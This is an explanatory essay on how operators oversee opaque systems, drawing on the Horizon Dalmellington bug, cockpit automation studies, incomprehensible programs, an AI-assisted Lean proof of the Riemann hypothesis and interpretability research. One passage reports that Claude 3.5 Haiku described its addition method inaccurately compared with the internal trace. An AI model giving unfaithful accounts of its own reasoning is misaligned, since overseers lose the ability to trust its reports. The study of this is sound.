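# How people understand, oversee and intervene in large symbolic systems they cannot see into

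## What is an opaque symbolic system, and what does operating one involve?

An opaque symbolic system is an engineered system that processes symbols, such as code, rules or text, in a way that the person in charge cannot follow from input to output. Flight automation, accounting programs, large libraries of code and AI language models can all fit this description. Pilots, clerks and engineers work with such systems, and their employers expect them to notice when something goes wrong and to step in. Research on how well they do this comes from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), computer science and philosophy.

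In the autumn of 2015, the subpostmistress at Dalmellington, in Scotland, moved £8,000 from her main branch to an "outreach" branch, a part-time counter that the Post Office runs from a van or a village hall. She used Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When the last screen asked her to press Enter, she pressed it, but the screen didn't change, so she pressed it three more times. Newsome (2016), at Fujitsu, reported in *The Dalmellington Error in Horizon* that every press had recorded a transfer of £8,000. Horizon therefore showed that the outreach branch had received £32,000 when it had received only £8,000 in cash, which left the branch £24,000 short.

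The cause lay earlier and out of sight. A colleague of Newsome's, Gavin Bell, explained the steps in an email to Rob Houghton of the Post Office, *Dalmellington error in Horizon*. A clerk starts to log on, leaves the opening checks half done and walks away. After a while the counter logs the clerk off by force, and an omission in the code leaves a record of the unfinished log-on in place. The next transfer inherits that record. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No 6) "Horizon Issues"*, from a 2019 case that subpostmasters brought against the Post Office, supplies the mechanism: at the end of a transfer the program checks a list of incomplete processes, and if the list is not empty it repeats the last part of its script, which records the transfer and prints the receipts. (The appendix places the repeats on the outgoing side of the transfer, Fujitsu on the incoming side.)

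Nothing on the screen showed any of this. The branch reports listed every transfer, but four entries look the same whether a program repeated a step or a clerk keyed in the sum four times. The Post Office's lawyers made this point at the trial, and the judge replied that it helped the other side because it meant the fault left no visible sign. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 possible occurrences since 2010. On the evidence before the court, the Post Office had not ultimately made any subpostmaster pay for a shortfall from this bug. Other alleged losses had far worse consequences. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were held responsible for small sums and others who were wrongly imprisoned.

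### The people and the system

Horizon is a symbolic system, meaning an engineered system whose inputs, outputs or internal steps are symbols such as code, rules, modes or text. The subpostmistress was its operator, a person who runs, supervises or answers for a system while it is working, whether or not they built it. An operator need not handle the controls much. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* describes pilots who switch between supervising automated activities as passive monitors and flying by hand as active controllers. At Dalmellington, the subpostmistress answered for the balance of a system whose code she could neither inspect nor change.

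A system is opaque when its operator cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because of its size, its form or what its owners hide. Opacity therefore depends on who is looking. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes this point, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys includes it in his definition. In that definition, which Ratti (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a process is "essentially" opaque to a person at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the elements of the process that matter. Everyday opacity is a weaker condition. The Dalmellington fault was opaque to Fujitsu's own engineers until they investigated it in late 2015. It would have stayed opaque to the subpostmistress, who had neither the code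 nor the training to read it.

She did have a mental model, the picture of a system that a person uses to explain and predict what it does. Hers presumably included the belief that pressing Enter finishes a transfer, which was true for most transfers.

Oversight means watching a system's behaviour to judge it and change it when needed. An intervention is an act that changes what a running system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing risk, for which an organisation has to designate and train particular people. By that definition, the subpostmistress was not overseeing Horizon. Yet she was in a position to see the error before anyone else, and the wider definition has the advantage of including people like her, who are responsible for oversight without having been appointed to do it.

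Finally, anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities such as beliefs, intentions or feelings to something that is not human. Fujitsu's briefing on the bug contains a mild case when it says that the checking mechanism, finding its list not empty, "thinks it has not finished". This shorthand does no harm to an engineer who knows that the program is testing a list, but it can mislead an operator who does not. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report that some pilots typed a new target into the flight computer without switching on any function to pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. A human crew member would have understood the number as a request.

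### Four kinds of system

Researchers have studied flight automation longer than other kinds of opaque symbolic system. Its central computer, the flight management system, can follow a route the pilots typed in, controlling height and direction for most of a flight. Pilots can also dial in a single heading, speed or altitude on a panel. Each choice puts the automation into a different mode, and the mode determines what a given input does. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft on which pilots set either a rate or an angle of descent through the same display, so that 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike and only a separate mode indication told them apart. Modes can also change without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or when the automation acts to keep it within safe limits.

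Rule programs turn law or bookkeeping into instructions, such as "if a claimant's income is above this figure, reduce the payment by that one." Some decide benefits and others keep accounts. Horizon has links to both kinds, since it grew out of a 1996 contract for a benefits payment card before the Post Office used the project to automate its branches. The operators of rule programs are caseworkers and counter staff, who usually neither help write the rules nor see them.

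Code libraries are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Proof libraries hold theorems that other proofs can use, each with a proof written in a language that a computer can check step by step. The operators of these libraries are the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. They can read any line. The proof checker verifies that each step follows from the ones before, but this doesn't show them why a long proof works.

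Language models are AI systems, trained on very large amounts of text, that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code or using websites, is called an AI agent. Its operator may be an office worker who typed a one-sentence instruction.

### Too many parts, or parts nobody can read

Programmers wrote Horizon in languages that other people can read. In its later version, most of the branch software was in Java, with a special Fujitsu language for sequences of steps such as a cash transfer. The system was difficult to understand because of its size. It had absorbed new clients, products and subcontractors' components since the 1990s, and one layer had to handle more than 25 million transactions a day. In *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, the trial judge, Fraser (2019), examined 29 numbered items,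 several of which had no effect on branch accounts, and found that the Dalmellington bug had effects from 2010 to 2015. Fujitsu's engineers found and corrected the faulty logic once they knew from a complaint where to look.

Reading the code is only part of following such a system. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, with its hardware and data. At Dalmellington, someone who knew the rules for cash transfers perfectly and had the full code would still have needed to know that the counter had earlier logged a clerk off halfway through the opening checks to understand what happened.

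A language model is opaque in another way. It takes in symbols and produces symbols, but everything in between is arithmetic. The program cuts the text into short pieces, replaces each piece with a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The constants in this arithmetic, called parameters, are set during training, when an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts their number at hundreds of billions or trillions in the leading models. An engineer can print out any parameter and see a number such as 0.013, but there is no comment explaining it, because nobody had a reason for that particular value.

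In Ratti's example from psychiatry, specialists who prepare brain scans for a conventional statistical model choose the features themselves, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can defend each choice by the standards of their field. A neural network, the type of program that includes language models, can instead construct its own features by taking weighted sums over regions of the image, and it is hard to tell whether these correspond to anything a psychiatrist would recognise. Humphreys called such representations implicit and distributed. People have to infer what they stand for, because their meaning is not explicit in any single part of the network.

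The two sources of opacity call for different remedies. More staff, better documentation and good search tools help with a program that is merely too long. They do much less for a model whose parameters are not reasons, though careful inference may recover some of what its internal patterns represent. Both sources can be present in one system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* finds virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque both "in practice", because of their size, and "in principle". "In principle" is weaker than it sounds, since it includes cases where the relevant mathematics is not yet known. Secrecy can add to either kind of opacity. Publishing a company's code or a model's parameters would remove the secrecy but not the opacity that comes from the other sources.

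### Wiener's three questions

If nobody can follow every step, an operator needs a more modest standard of understanding, and the most useful one comes from aviation. Wiener (1989), *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reports Earl Wiener's three-year study of crews flying the then new Boeing 757 at two American airlines. Sarter and Woods quote his summary of the questions pilots in computerised cockpits most often ask about the automation: What is it doing? Why did it do that? What will it do next?

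Taken as a test, the questions cover the system's present state, the cause of its behaviour and its future. An operator can answer one without being able to answer another, as happened in an incident a pilot described to Sarter and Woods. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control held them at 29,000 and they did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point on the display where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level. The crew could see this, but by the time they had worked out why, the speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path, setting off an alert at air traffic control.

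A pilot can answer all three questions without knowing the code, given a sound grasp of the modes and of the figures currently in force. But operators can't always tell whether their answers are correct. Anyone looking at the Dalmellington accounts could have answered "why" at once, with "she entered it four times", and been wrong. Sarter and Woods proposed a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?", which is about the system's history, and that history is what mattered at Dalmellington.

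In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that his findings probably applied equally to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing. The question of why a system produced a result is hardest to answer for language models. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box*, most current techniques for explaining such systems work after the fact, for example by fitting a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to the system's outputs. The operator gets a plausible explanation of the result, but the system may have reached it another way.

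### What each intervention requires

According to Gaube and colleagues, people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. How much they need to understand depends on the action.

| Intervention | What the operator does | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the system where it is | That something may be wrong, and whether the task can safely wait |
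| Escalate | Passes a doubtful case to someone else | Who has the knowledge or authority to judge it |
| Correct | Replaces a single output | What the right output would be |
| Redirect | Changes an instruction, target or mode | Which input governs the behaviour now, and what it does in the current mode |
| Override | Sets aside a decision of the system and substitutes another | Why the decision is wrong in this case, and how to stop the system reversing the change |
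| Take over | Does the task by hand | How to disengage the system, and the exact state of the task at that moment |
| Repair or retrain | Changes the system itself | The cause of the fault, and what else the change will affect |
| Shut down | Ends the system's operation | What depends on the system, and what it will leave unfinished |

Correcting an output can require little knowledge of the system that produced it. The Post Office or the subpostmasters corrected 108 of the 112 possible occurrences of the Dalmellington bug at the time, because they knew how much cash had moved and did not need to know why the figures were wrong. In terms that Ratti adapts from work on autonomous weapons, they could track whether the output met the standard without being able to trace how it came about. But each correction removed the evidence of a fault and left the fault in place. Escalation did not make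 up for the lost evidence, since Fujitsu's records showed only one call about the problem to its specialist support team in 2015 and none in the five years before.

Redirecting a system takes more knowledge, and an operator who lacks it may have to do something more drastic. Another crew in Sarter and Woods's collection was on its final descent, with the automation locked on to the runway's guidance signals, when air traffic control told it to hold its altitude and turn left. The pilots selected the modes for holding altitude and changing heading, but neither engaged because the approach mode was still active and they did not know how to release it. So they switched off all the automatic flight systems and flew by hand.

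They could do that because pilots can fly without the automation. A branch that switched off Horizon could not have carried on its post office business, and a benefits office that switched off its system could not have paid its claimants. Even a brief stop can have effects that the operator does not see. The trouble at Dalmellington began when the counter automatically logged the user off after a period of inactivity, and a process left unfinished by the log-off carried over into the next transfer.

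## Why can nobody understand some large systems in full?

Fujitsu's engineers could repair the Dalmellington bug without understanding the whole of Horizon, and probably nobody did understand all of it. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that large programs tend to become systems that nobody fully understands. He made the case in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, a 1972 article in *Science*, and at greater length in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

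### How a program loses its authors

Weizenbaum argues that nobody fully understands some large programs because of how organisations build them. Many programmers work on a large program over many years. Each writes or patches one part, and most of them move on. Eventually nobody can state the rules by which the program reaches its results. The people who maintain it dare not change parts they do not understand, because they may break something elsewhere, so they add new parts and leave the old ones alone. By then the organisation depends on the program too much to stop using it. Anyone who wants to dispute a result finds, in the words of Weizenbaum's 1972 article, "no theory with which one can agree or disagree" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on his work).

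Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and Weizenbaum's colleague at MIT, had described the same process in 1967 with less alarm. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, reproduces the passage. Minsky wrote that a programmer who keeps making changes he only partly understands loses track of the details and begins to hope the program will work instead of knowing that it will. When several programmers do this separately, each testing the program on different examples, it may become more effective even though none of them understands it, or it may become worse. Minsky therefore objected to the common saying that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do, because there is no one programmer.

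Ronni Rosenberg's thesis groups the causes under the programming process, complexity and gradual change. Her account of the programming process is mostly about management. Firms split the work into narrow jobs and discourage coders from asking how the pieces fit together. Deadlines leave little time for testing or documentation, so programmers use quick patches, and the people who got a system running leave for the next project before the system's problems appear. Obscure code costs more to maintain than clear code, but the extra cost is not in the budget of the project that produced it.

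She was more sceptical of the argument that modern society was too complicated to run without computers. She replied that most large systems of the time dealt with sheer quantity rather than complexity, and that some created the complexity they were supposed to manage. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, praised the college's bookkeeping system for keeping many thousands of accounts accurately, but acknowledged that it had produced so much intricate information that people could no longer cope with it unaided.

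Gradual change makes a system harder to understand even when every programmer is careful. The team that has to deal with a fault rarely designed the system. The data change as well, and in a system built around a large database it can be hard to tell where the program ends and the data begin. The counter at Dalmellington malfunctioned because of a leftover record, which is data, but the record survived only because of an omission in the code.

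Rosenberg's evidence is thin. She measured nothing and relied on books about programming and on conversations with computer scientists, most of whom had a favourite example of an incomprehensible system, often an operating system. Horizon matches her description in its size, age and many contributors, yet engineers did find and correct one of its faults. Its history therefore supports the claim that nobody understands the whole of a system, but not the stronger claim that nobody can work out a given part of it.

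In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, which they take with them when they leave. He considered the code and its documentation secondary. By a theory he meant the ability to explain how each part of the program relates to the work it is for, why that part takes the form it does, and where a proposed change would best fit.

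Naur's chief example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group wrote it, and a second group took it over to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and the first group's personal advice. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities already in the design and would have spoiled it with patches. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions. Some years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's guidance, Naur could still make out the original structure, but their additions had made it useless. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that documentation alone cannot revive it. He based this strong conclusion on only a few cases from his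 own experience, but it does explain why people who inherit a system so often find that complete documentation is not enough.

Time is a separate obstacle, because people may take much longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine takes to act. At Dalmellington the delay was about five years. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (not the Earl Wiener of the cockpit studies) raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), partly with game-playing programs in mind, one of which had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand every element of any machine they build, but argued that their criticism will come too late to matter if the machine acts long before they have worked it out.

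### Understanding for whom, and by what standard

Rosenberg, too, held that opacity depends on who is looking, and added that it also depends on what they are using the system for and the criteria they judge it by. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but obscure to the analysts who have to modify it. The same user may understand a system well enough to trust it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it.

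Her thesis describes several levels at which a person can understand a system. At the lowest level, understanding the output means being able to trace the program's operations or redo the calculation and confirm the result. People seldom do this in business. Kemeny pointed out that a salaried employee cannot spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg added that colleagues may regard someone who checks the computer's results as behind the times.

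At the next level, people understand the theory of what the system is supposed to do well enough to predict its results and recognise a wrong one. This takes far less effort than following every operation. But the program may not behave as the theory says it should, so its users also need evidence from testing, preferably on the hardest cases. And when a result is wrong, somebody still has to understand the code to know which lines to change.

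A system can also be incomprehensible even when every line of its code is clear. Rosenberg's example is the computer system that the Bank of America built in the late 1960s. Its designers discovered that no complete set of rules governed the bank's work. Staff had handled unusual cases informally, often one at a time, taking the client's circumstances into account. A program needs rules, so the designers had to establish some, and these discouraged the personal decisions staff were used to making. A clerk using such a system may depend on someone else's description of the clerk's job without ever having seen that description. The clerk could learn the rules by reading the program, but not why those rules should represent the work.

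### MACSYMA, or doing without the code

Hardly anyone would fully understand any large system if that meant understanding every line. Rosenberg responded to that worry with the example of MACSYMA, a very large algebra program developed at MIT. Suppose a user asks it for a function whose derivative is x cos x, and it returns x sin x + cos x. The user can check the answer by differentiating it. The derivative of x sin x is sin x + x cos x and the derivative of cos x is −sin x, which add up to x cos x. The check takes a minute and requires no knowledge of how MACSYMA found the answer.

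According to Rosenberg, users of MACSYMA give up local understanding of the program's details but keep a global understanding of what it is meant to do and how it does it. They can do this because calculus, the theory behind the program, is settled and existed long before it. She made the same point about DENDRAL, which was built on the theory of mass spectrometry. She quotes a 1979 lecture in which Weizenbaum likewise said that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are "models of very robust theories". On this view, the programs he had complained about were incomprehensible less because of their size than because their users had no theory to check them against.

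The example works well partly because checking an integral is easier than finding one. If MACSYMA reports that no formula exists, the user has nothing to differentiate and must either trust the program or study its method. Horizon also had a robust theory, the rules of bookkeeping, but people could use those rules only to establish that the Dalmellington accounts were wrong, not to find out how the extra entries had got there. A program that ranks job applicants has no comparable theory, because people disagree about what a correct ranking would be.

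### Checking what nobody has read

Some computer scientists hoped to avoid the problem by proving programs correct, as mathematicians prove theorems. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticized this idea in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use it in other work, not merely because someone has written out a chain of logical steps. A proof that a program is correct gets no such treatment, because it is too long and dull for anyone to want to read. They imagined a programmer who feeds a short program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know how the program behaves outside the conditions that the proof assumes.

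They also objected that a proof shows only that a program matches a formal description of what it should do. For a real system such as payroll, that description is long and likely to change, and it may contain errors.

The first of these arguments was severely tested in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, extended to complex numbers. It states that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function equals zero has real part ½. The positions of these points determine how far the distribution of the prime numbers can stray from its average. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which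 a computer can check every step, and did not publish a paper.

A proof in this form is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People can trust the result without reading 17 million lines, but they have to read the short statement that the proof claims to establish and trust the kernel, the part of Lean that decides whether each step follows from the rules.

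The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is identical to Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

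*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas and found no errors.

So De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to think that mathematicians would not believe a proof that nobody had read, since specialists had "full confidence" in one within a day. There was a social process, but it consisted of comparing the results of checking programs, and people read the proof afterwards. The objection about descriptions holds up better. The Riemann hypothesis has a precise statement that number theorists have agreed on for generations. Nobody has such a statement for "this branch's accounts are right" or "this claimant received the correct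 benefit", and writing one would be much of the work.

Another claimed proof of the same hypothesis, posted on the same day, shows that readability guarantees little. Alessandro Masullo wrote it without AI, in 940 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it appeared, readers using AI models had reported problems. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, some ninety people and their coding agents then translated the argument into Lean. They found that 293 statements were false as printed and that one step, on which everything else depended, was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

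Even a readable account published alongside a computer-checked proof may not help people understand what was checked. According to Torres's summary of work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, the Lean proof of a fluid-flow result announced by OpenAI did not correspond to the written proof. The computer had checked only the Lean version, so a mathematician who studied the written proof was studying an argument that nobody had checked.

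### What mathematicians understand of the Riemann proof

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, announced the Riemann proof together with two other AI-assisted results. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the three from most to least "digested", with the Riemann proof last. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told *The Register*, in a remark McBurnett quotes, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

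Since then mathematicians have understood parts of it. Michael Rubinstein, with the help of three AI systems, has written a 265-page guide that follows the argument for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The inequality depends on thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which the draft of 22 November proves outright. Readers can follow the outline of the argument and see where the gaps are. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has produced a 73-page account that also lists the steps it assumes without proof, and Bartosz Naskręcki has built an interactive map of the proof with links to the Lean code.

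Much of the length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original, and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Both prove the same theorems, and the short version passed all of Rubinstein's checks. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had already said he would bet that most of the proof was unnecessary. He had also given the length of the written version as more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke (the true one was about 60,000). The number of lines is thus a poor guide to how hard an idea is to grasp. Part of the difficulty for someone who met the proof on 20 November came from how Alpöge and Claude happened to have worked.

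In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that even an argument that is certainly correct isn't a proof unless people can share it, understand it and gain insight from it. They concede that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete, with tacit assumptions and small mistakes. This makes their definition awkward, because it would count many flawed arguments as proofs but exclude one of the most thoroughly checked arguments in history. Their complaint is stronger when it doesn't depend on the word "proof". So far the work has established that the Riemann hypothesis is true but has given few people any insight into why.

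In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) had no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI had released in October, they could use those ideas to do all sorts of new things. Rosenberg's point about purposes applies here. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis as one step in another argument can use it now, knowing only what it states, but someone who wants to adapt the method to a different problem has to know how it works.

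Alternatively, whoever takes over the code needs an AI system that can work with it. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to a related hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems hold. In both this case and Sernau's rewriting, people took over code that an AI had largely written, and the work went better than Naur's account would suggest. A small team rebuilt those 17 million lines in five days, although no group of people held the theory of them.

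The team had two advantages that most maintainers lack. It worked with the same AI model that had helped write the original, and it could use Lean to check after every change whether the theorems still held. Tests for ordinary software cover only some of the cases somebody thought of. A team that inherits an accounting system or a set of benefit rules from an AI could rewrite it just as fast, but would have no comparable way to find out what it had broken.

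An AI system can also help with the explaining, as it did for Rubinstein and Adriazola. But in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao called AI's record at explaining "decidedly mixed". Such systems tend to explain trivial steps at length and say too little about the interesting ones, which someone trying to recover the theory of a program needs to understand.

### Inside a language model

The language model that helped to find the proof is much harder to understand than the proof. A patient expert can look up the meaning of every line of the Lean code, but nobody assigned meanings to the model's parameters. No settled theory describes what a good answer to an arbitrary question looks like, so the model's users cannot do what MACSYMA's users did.

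Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable approximation of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced which internal features influenced which others. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to find its last digit, then combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The trace showed that this explanation was wrong. But tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the mechanism.

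## How do operators picture a system they cannot see into, and how does the picture fail?

Few operators have research tools like those that Lindsey's team used on Claude. Most rely on a mental model, which they build from instruction, experience with the system, and analogy with other systems they know. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman contrasted such models with conceptual models, the accurate and complete descriptions that designers and teachers draw up. A mental model need not be accurate, and usually isn't, but it has to let the operator predict what the system will do. The operator keeps changing it until it works well enough.

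### How the picture forms

Norman watched people do arithmetic on three kinds of pocket calculator while they thought aloud, and asked them how the machines worked. All of them had reasonable experience, yet they seemed to distrust either the calculator or their own understanding of it. The simplest calculator needed two presses of the CLEAR key to empty all the registers where it stored numbers. The other two did not need clearing before a new problem. People cleared all three anyway, often several times, and gave reasons such as "sometimes it doesn't register". But when a problem on the simplest calculator required clearing the display halfway through, one person balked, unsure whether this would also erase the stored numbers.

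Norman called such habits superstitious but thought them sensible. People could use one rule on every calculator without counting presses or remembering which machine was which, and an extra press had almost no downside. The same habit can be expensive on a system that acts on every press, as Horizon did at Dalmellington.

Norman drew six properties of mental models from these observations and others of people using text editors, cameras and aircraft. The models are incomplete, and people have a limited ability to "run" them in their heads to see what would happen next. They are unstable, because people forget details they have not used for a while. They lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. They contain superstitions, which people keep because doing so saves thought. They are also parsimonious, in that people will take extra physical steps to avoid planning. Norman gave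 no counts, and some of his observations were informal. Later studies of pilots measured several of these properties.

People also overestimate how complete their models are. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

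One likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. A functional mental model covers how to use a system, and a structural model also covers how it works inside. An operator with a good functional model gets the right results on most days, so daily work gives little sign that the structural part is missing. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make explanations easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

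### What pilots knew about the flight computer

Airline pilots get far more training on their equipment than people who use calculators, and they are checked regularly. Sarter and Woods studied how well pilots of the Boeing 737-300 understood its flight management system. They first surveyed 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that the system had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots new to computerised cockpits, 54 per cent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of the 19 who had flown another such aircraft. These figures may not hold for the whole airline, because few pilots replied and those with problems to report may have been more likely to do so.

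In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the vertical path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate what the aircraft would do to stay on it. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, if a pilot selects too steep a climb, the automation stops holding the chosen rate of climb to protect the airspeed. Nine reports concerned figures that did not carry over from one page of the computer to another. A crew that enters a lower cruising speed may assume that the speed on the descent page has changed too. If that page still holds a higher speed, the aircraft speeds up when the crew expects it to slow down.

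Pilots also treated the computer that holds the typed route and the panel for dialling in single values as two systems, though to an engineer they are parts of one. Pilots talked of "escaping" to the panel when the typing became too complicated or time ran short. This picture has some basis, because a mode selected on the panel generally keeps one target value until the pilot changes it, whereas the computer works through a whole sequence by itself. The picture fails where the two interact. A programmed descent begins only if the pilot has also dialled a lower altitude into the panel, and pilots who forgot to do so were surprised when the aircraft stayed at its cruising height.

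Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 during fifteen simulator sessions. The crews mastered the basic operations within the first few sessions. Later, when the instructors introduced failures and unusual situations, the pilots' mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might have what psychologists call inert knowledge, able to describe correctly what the automatic throttles do during takeoff but unable to apply this when the crew has to abandon the takeoff.

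For the third study, Sarter and Woods designed a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the difficulties they had collected. Twenty airline pilots flew it. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours on computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on it. An observer noted what the pilots did and, at quiet moments, asked them to predict what the automation would do or say how they would handle an event. Fewer than six had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on the tasks below.

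| Task or question | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | Below 64 knots the automatic throttles return to takeoff power unless the pilot disconnects them | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting them |
| Predict two key mode indications during takeoff | One shows that the automatic throttles are in charge, the other that the pilot can now override them | 12 named only one, 3 named neither |
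| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Below 2,000 feet | 15 of 20 did not know the height |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's guidance signals | Three methods work, but pressing the approach button again does not | 7 knew no method, and another 7 mixed methods that work with ones that don't |
| Explain how the aircraft keeps its speed in two kinds of programmed descent | The method differs between them | 11 did not know for one kind, 12 for the other |
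| Say what happens if the vertical guidance signal fails | The effects differ above and below 1,500 feet | 46 per cent did not know for the higher case, 85 per cent for the lower |

Asked how they would abandon the takeoff, pilots usually said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines' thrust and brake. Three of the sixteen realised what they had left out when the researchers asked directly about the automatic throttles. One of the four who answered correctly at once was following what he thought was standard procedure and did not know why it mattered. Lack of knowledge does not explain everything in the table. When the vertical guidance signal failed, its symbols vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to notice.

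Experience helped with some things. Two of the fourteen line pilots and five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to switch on a mode to pursue it. But Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the groups on any task in the table. Pilots seldom have to abandon a takeoff in normal service, so they rarely find out that they would do it wrong. One of them remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods took this and similar comments as signs of overconfidence, since the pilots did worse than their survey answers had suggested. The comparison is loose, because the survey asked about the system in general and the simulated flight concentrated on its most difficult parts.

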